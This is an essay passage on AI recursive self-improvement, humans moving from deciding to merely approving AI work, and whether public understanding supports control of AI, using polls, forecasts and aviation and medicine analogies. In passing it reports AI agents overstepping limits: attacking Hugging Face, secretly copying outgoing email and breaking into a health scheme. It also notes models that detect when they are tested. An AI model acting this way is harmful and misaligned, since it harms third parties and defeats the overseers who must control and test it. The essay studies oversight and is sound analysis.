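The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *s* of a job becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Suppose writing code takes 60 per cent of the time on a project, and reviewing it and deciding what to do take the other 40. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project goes only 2.2 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times faster.

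As long as people do the remaining 40 per cent at their old speed, they limit how much the company gains from better coding agents. The company can speed up further only by changing their part of the work, such as by handing some of it to AI. People may therefore leave the process gradually, without anybody deciding that they should.

### From feedback to explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme case, an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

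The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that better machines may fail to cause an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or if something else, such as computing power for experiments, runs short. They ask when progress would become *self-sustaining*, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computers. That requires

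*r* × *e* × *c* > 1,

where

- *r* is the return to research: how much more efficient AI algorithms become, in percentage terms, when research effort rises by 1 per cent;
- *e* is how much research effort effectively grows when AI becomes one unit more capable;
- *c* is how many units of capability AI gains for a given proportional rise in the efficiency of its algorithms.

They measure capability in points on an index compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Their rough estimates are 1 for *r* and 6.5 for *c*, so *e* would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. They put it at around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is then

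1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59.

Suppose researchers find an improvement worth 10 units of progress. Better AI then helps them find another 5.9, those help them find 3.4, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 24 units, more than double the original improvement. If *e* doubled to 18 per cent, the product of the three numbers would be 1.17. The first 10 units would then lead to 11.7, then 13.7, then 16, and the gains would keep growing until one of the three numbers fell.

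The estimate could easily be wrong. The figure for *e* depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which range from 1.4 to about 4 times the old level. The value of *r* assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. If that were right and nothing else changed, *r* would be about 2.1 and the product 1.2, above the threshold.

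Epoch's index gives some reason to doubt the higher estimate. With *c* at 6.5, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would add 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points a year. That is about as much as the index has risen each year in total, and some of that rise should have come from companies using several times more computing power each year to train their models. A threefold gain in efficiency would add only about 7 points a year, so added computing power could account for some of the rest.

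### Has it started?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The evidence supports this if he meant that AI already helps build better AI, since a product of 0.59 is a substantial feedback loop, but the evidence so far is against the stronger claim that progress already sustains itself.

If AI progress were a self-sustaining loop, scores on Epoch's index should rise faster and faster. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 or 15 for the trend since 2024. Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), adds that OpenAI's models have made little progress on the company's real research tasks.

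A steady line doesn't prove that the loop is weak, because AI may be helping more while the remaining problems get harder, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of *e* has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Any such acceleration might be narrow. AI could become much better at tasks that a computer can score, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the rest of research.

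Whether there is an explosion is a separate question from who is in charge. AI could do all of a company's research without progress accelerating, if ideas became harder to find as fast as the machines improved. Progress could also accelerate while people still chose every project. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that AI doing a growing share of research doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. So a rise in Anthropic's index from 26 to 60 per cent would be a serious matter for human control even if Epoch's line stayed straight.

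### Decisions and approvals

A decision-maker compares several options and picks one, while an approver accepts or rejects an option that someone or something else picked. Either way, a human is in the loop, but an approver usually doesn't see the options that the agent discarded.

For most code at the leading companies, people have moved from deciding to approving, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine they didn't even approve. People still choose the goals, the tests and the budget. According to eWeek, people at OpenAI decide what needs doing and agents do limited parts of it. People also decide whether to release a model and whether to pause, as both companies did in 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that the company published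 its figures on acceleration.

Researchers still choose the next step in a research project. But according to gentic.news, Anthropic compared its best model's choice with the researcher's, and the model's was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If that holds up in ordinary work, researchers will have good reason to accept the model's suggestion, and this will become another decision that they approve rather than make.

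The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks it is heading for a future in which people keep setting the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At 10,000, each person would be responsible for the work of 100. If she spent an entire eight-hour day checking it, she would have less than five minutes for each worker's daily output. At 100,000, she would have about 29 seconds. She could still set goals and read a small sample of the results closely, but she would have to choose the sample well. She couldn't safely skip results just because they scored highly, since the version with the perfect score in the experiment with the markers was the one that most needed a close reading.

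## Does control depend on public understanding?

Hardly anyone outside the AI companies can do that close reading. Ignorance harms control in different ways depending on who lacks the understanding, because the public, officials and developers play different parts in controlling AI.

### Whose ignorance matters?

Members of the public who misunderstand AI may trust an agent with work it can't do or demand protection from the wrong danger. They do little immediate harm, though, because they don't control the systems. More public knowledge of AI would not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face any sooner.

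Officials who don't understand a technology have to rely on the companies that make it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. US regulators had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulators about the software. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators might have prevented the crashes if they had been better informed, but educating passengers couldn't have.

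If developers don't understand why their system did something, nobody else can find out by asking them. When an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email, the company could only suggest a likely cause. A regulator can demand every document a company has, but those documents won't explain behavior that the company doesn't understand.

### What people know

Most surveys measure what people have heard about AI or how much they think they know. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 per cent of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI in February 2026, up from 26 per cent in 2022. When the Pew Research Center survey asked 5,119 adults what technology AI brought to mind, about three in ten first thought of chatbots and 8 per cent thought of robots or science fiction. Someone who has heard a lot about chatbots may still know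 little about agents.

People tend to rate their own knowledge of AI highly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70 per cent of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Of those adults, 68 per cent said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 53 per cent said they knew which kinds of products use it.

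Results are worse when pollsters test what people know. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Of those surveyed, 45 per cent thought that when somebody asks ChatGPT something, it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. The model composes its reply from patterns it learned in training, though the first answer isn't absurd, because ChatGPT can search the web.

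If these samples are comparable, at least

70 + 45 + 21 − 100 = 36 per cent

of Americans call themselves knowledgeable and also hold one of these two mistaken beliefs. With Gallup's 2024 figure, the minimum is 30 per cent.

Both beliefs imply that somebody wrote the answer in advance, much as Wiener's man in the street supposed. Someone who believes this might expect OpenAI to find and delete the line of code that made its agents attack Hugging Face. But a single question about chatbots doesn't show whether people understand what an agent can do with a password.

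### What people fear and want

Pollsters ask about attitudes far more often than about knowledge. In the same February survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow and 16 per cent weren't sure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published in October, that put the first three figures at 64, 27 and 8 per cent, with almost nobody undecided. Nearly the same share in both polls thought AI was advancing too quickly, but the other answers may depend more on whether the pollster lets people say they don't know.

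Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in late June and found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In that poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Losing the ability to make decisions without AI is close to passive loss of control, and nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of it as saw a high risk of extinction.

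In the 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country. The average was 54 per cent, and the figure in Singapore was 81 per cent. Across the 30 countries, 59 per cent of people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

Most Americans want regulation anyway, though how strongly they seem to want it depends on the question. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. But when a survey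 in all 50 states asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough, only 41 per cent said not far enough, 27 per cent said too far, and about a third weren't sure.

These fears have begun to affect politics. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reports that before the November elections some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the White House's AI policy, especially its support for data centres. About two thirds of Americans oppose new ones. Unlike a training run, a data centre is something people can see and complain about to the local council. Blocking data centres might slow AI development somewhat, but it wouldn't make a company keep its agents inside their test environment. Better understanding could help people press for rules that address the danger they fear.

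### How well do experts see ahead?

An official who doesn't understand AI can ask experts, but experts have also found its progress hard to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between 20 April and 11 May, of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute asked them when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with 80 per cent success. It also asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

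The doubling time that a forecast implies is

*months* / log₂(*final length* / *initial length*).

For example, the experts' median forecasts were 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and eight hours for 2030. If 2030 means the middle of that year, this is 1.23 doublings in 42 months, or one doubling every 34 months.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Year for 8-hour tasks | Implied doubling time, rest of 2026 | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
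|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |

All three groups' median forecasts for 2026 were close to METR's long-run trend of a doubling every seven months, but their forecasts for later years implied a sharp slowdown. The medians come from separate questions, so any given forecaster may not have expected this pattern. Some may have had a good reason to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power.

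On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year more than seven months early, and was less than half an hour short of the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts. If the task length then doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours around the end of February 2027, about three years earlier than the experts' median forecast.

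Knowing about AI seems to help, since the experts' forecasts were much closer to the trend than the public's. But the superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting record rather than AI expertise, were closer still on the eight-hour question. The experts did better in an earlier case, giving AI an 8.6 per cent chance of the gold-level result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, compared with the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). These forecasts were not necessarily unreasonable, because events with an 8.6 per cent chance should happen about once in 12 times. But a government that had planned only for what its advisers thought likely would have been unprepared.

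Experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders know more about unreleased models, but they also want to sell products and influence rules, so an official can't simply believe whoever knows most.

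An official also has to read carefully. According to the highlights of Stanford HAI's chapter on public opinion, experts expect generative AI to assist 80 per cent of American work hours by 2030, but the chapter itself gives 18 per cent. One who read only the highlights would overestimate the forecast more than fourfold.

### What experts expected in 2022

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would be designed so that people could easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency*, published by Pew in 2023, reports that 540 people responded in some way. Of these, 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

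The organisers invited people from a database and took the views of those who answered, so the result doesn't represent experts in general. The yes side may also look larger than it was, because Pew Research Center describes it as those who "hope or expect" that people will be in control, which could include people who hope for this but think it unlikely.

The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. Among the pessimists, the lawyer Christopher Savage suspected that most AI systems would come from organisations with an interest in steering people's decisions. Paul Jones, an information scientist, noted that people can override a search engine's defaults but hardly ever do. Heather Roff, who studies military technology, thought most users didn't understand AI, didn't care how it worked, and became lazy about watching it. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought people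 should instead ask which humans are in control and whether those humans understand the consequences.

Among the optimists, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy expected that within a decade laws would set high standards for human oversight and shut down systems that failed to meet them. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, argued that people would be able to override most automated decisions, and that nobody would buy a system that didn't improve their lives. In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the computer scientist Raymond Perrault thought control mattered more as the risk and consequences of error increased. He doubted that anyone would ever completely automate life-and-death health decisions.

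Four years later, Rotenberg looks partly right. The EU passed such a law but postponed its main obligations for high-risk systems. Jones's point about overrides fits Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command they could have refused. Atkinson's argument about buyers doesn't cover harm to people who never bought the system, such as the staff at Hugging Face who had to defend against OpenAI's agents.

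### Planes and medicines

Governments regulate autopilots and medicines fairly well, though few passengers could explain how an autopilot works and few patients know what their tablets do inside the body. Sometimes even a medicine's makers didn't know how it worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors could use it safely in the meantime because they could see what it did to patients.

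The thalidomide case shows that the public can help control a technology without much technical knowledge, as long as officials understand the evidence. In 1960 a company applied to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval despite repeated pressure because the company's evidence of safety was too thin. She didn't know then that the drug caused birth defects. Elsewhere it harmed more than 10,000 babies. When Americans learned in 1962 what they had escaped, public anger helped push a stalled drug bill through Congress within months.

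She also had the power to say no. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR have experts who can judge an AI company's evidence, but they depend largely on the access companies give them. The United States doesn't require AI developers to have a licence, so no official there can withhold one, and experts who have doubts can only publish them.

Medicines also change slowly. A new drug usually spends years in trials, and the tablet in the pharmacy is the same as the one patients took in the trial. AI companies replace their models every few months, and some models can apparently detect when they are being tested, which a drug can't do. So the case of aspirin is less reassuring than it looks. People can do without an explanation of the mechanism if tests are a good guide to later behaviour, but with AI they often can't be sure of that.

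Failures in aviation are hard to hide, because planes crash in public and carry recorders. Failures in medicine can take longer to discover. Thalidomide had been on sale for about four years before doctors connected it with birth defects. AI companies keep detailed records of what their agents did, but outsiders may learn of a failure only if the company tells them, as in the Medicare case. Neil Davies, another contributor to Pew's essays, warned that with widespread autonomous systems "mistakes get buried and failures aren't shared", although people need both in order to learn.

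Aviation and medicines therefore show that a technology can be controlled without the public understanding how it works. AI has only some of the conditions that made control possible in those cases, so they don't show that AI is under control. Teaching everyone about neural networks wouldn't create the missing conditions, but voters could press for regulators with access to AI companies' records and the power to refuse approval.

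Consent is still one argument for public understanding. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing how to perform it, but she has to know the main risks and be free to refuse. When an AI agent broke into an Australian health scheme, the people in the scheme had no such choice. People who can't refuse individually can consent only through their representatives, and to do that they need a rough idea of what they are accepting. For instance, they should know that developers can't always explain or predict what their models do. Most people who think ChatGPT follows a script probably don't know this.

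### What would help?

Teaching people about AI would probably make them more careful about using it. In studies published in 2025, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it, partly because it seemed magical to them. The evidence is mostly correlational, so it doesn't prove that a course would change anyone's behaviour. Teaching also does little to prevent careless approvals, since automation bias persists even in people who have been warned about it.

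The most useful lessons may be practical. The manager with an email agent gains little from learning how a model predicts words, and more from learning which accounts the agent can access, how to withdraw that access, and why its report that a job is done isn't proof. A course could test what people have learned by giving them a working agent and seeing whether they can limit and stop it, which would be better evidence than asking whether they feel knowledgeable.

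Citizens' assemblies can help with questions that experts can't settle, such as how much delay in AI's benefits people would accept for a lower risk of catastrophe. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence on abortion over five weekends and recommended changing the constitution. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters agreed. This suggests that ordinary people can work through a difficult subject and reach a view that the wider public shares. But an assembly's recommendations have no influence unless politicians act on them. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", and then dropped or weakened many of them.

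An assembly on AI would also take time. Ireland needed about a year and a half from the first meeting to the vote, and by then rules for particular models would be out of date. But people's views on acceptable risk probably change more slowly than the models, so an assembly would do better to concentrate on those views. It might be especially useful to the third of Americans who aren't sure whether regulation will go too far.

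Mandatory disclosure is popular, with 79 per cent of people in the Ipsos survey wanting companies to disclose when a product uses AI. Evidence from other fields on what labels achieve is less encouraging. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20 per cent. When Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019, they found no such effect, and attributed much of the apparent improvement to an earlier salmonella outbreak.

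Disclosure to people who can act on it is more promising. In the Medicare case, a rule requiring a report within a day would have cut the total delay from 88 days to 60. OpenAI took most of those 60 days to notice the breach, and a reporting rule could not have shortened that time. Outside testers might find some such problems sooner. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 72 per cent of Americans in the 2025 Gallup survey wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests.

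Public scientific panels can give officials advice that doesn't come from AI companies. The members of the UN's panel serve in their personal capacity, and Dickinson, in *AI explained*, describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel can therefore tell governments that a safeguard lacks evidence that it works, but it can't make anyone fix the safeguard. Its members are also prone to the same errors as other experts about the pace of AI. The panel could limit the harm from these errors by publishing the full range of its members' forecasts, with dates, and later checking their accuracy. Officials would then know how far to trust the panel, and could prepare for faster progress than its typical member expects.
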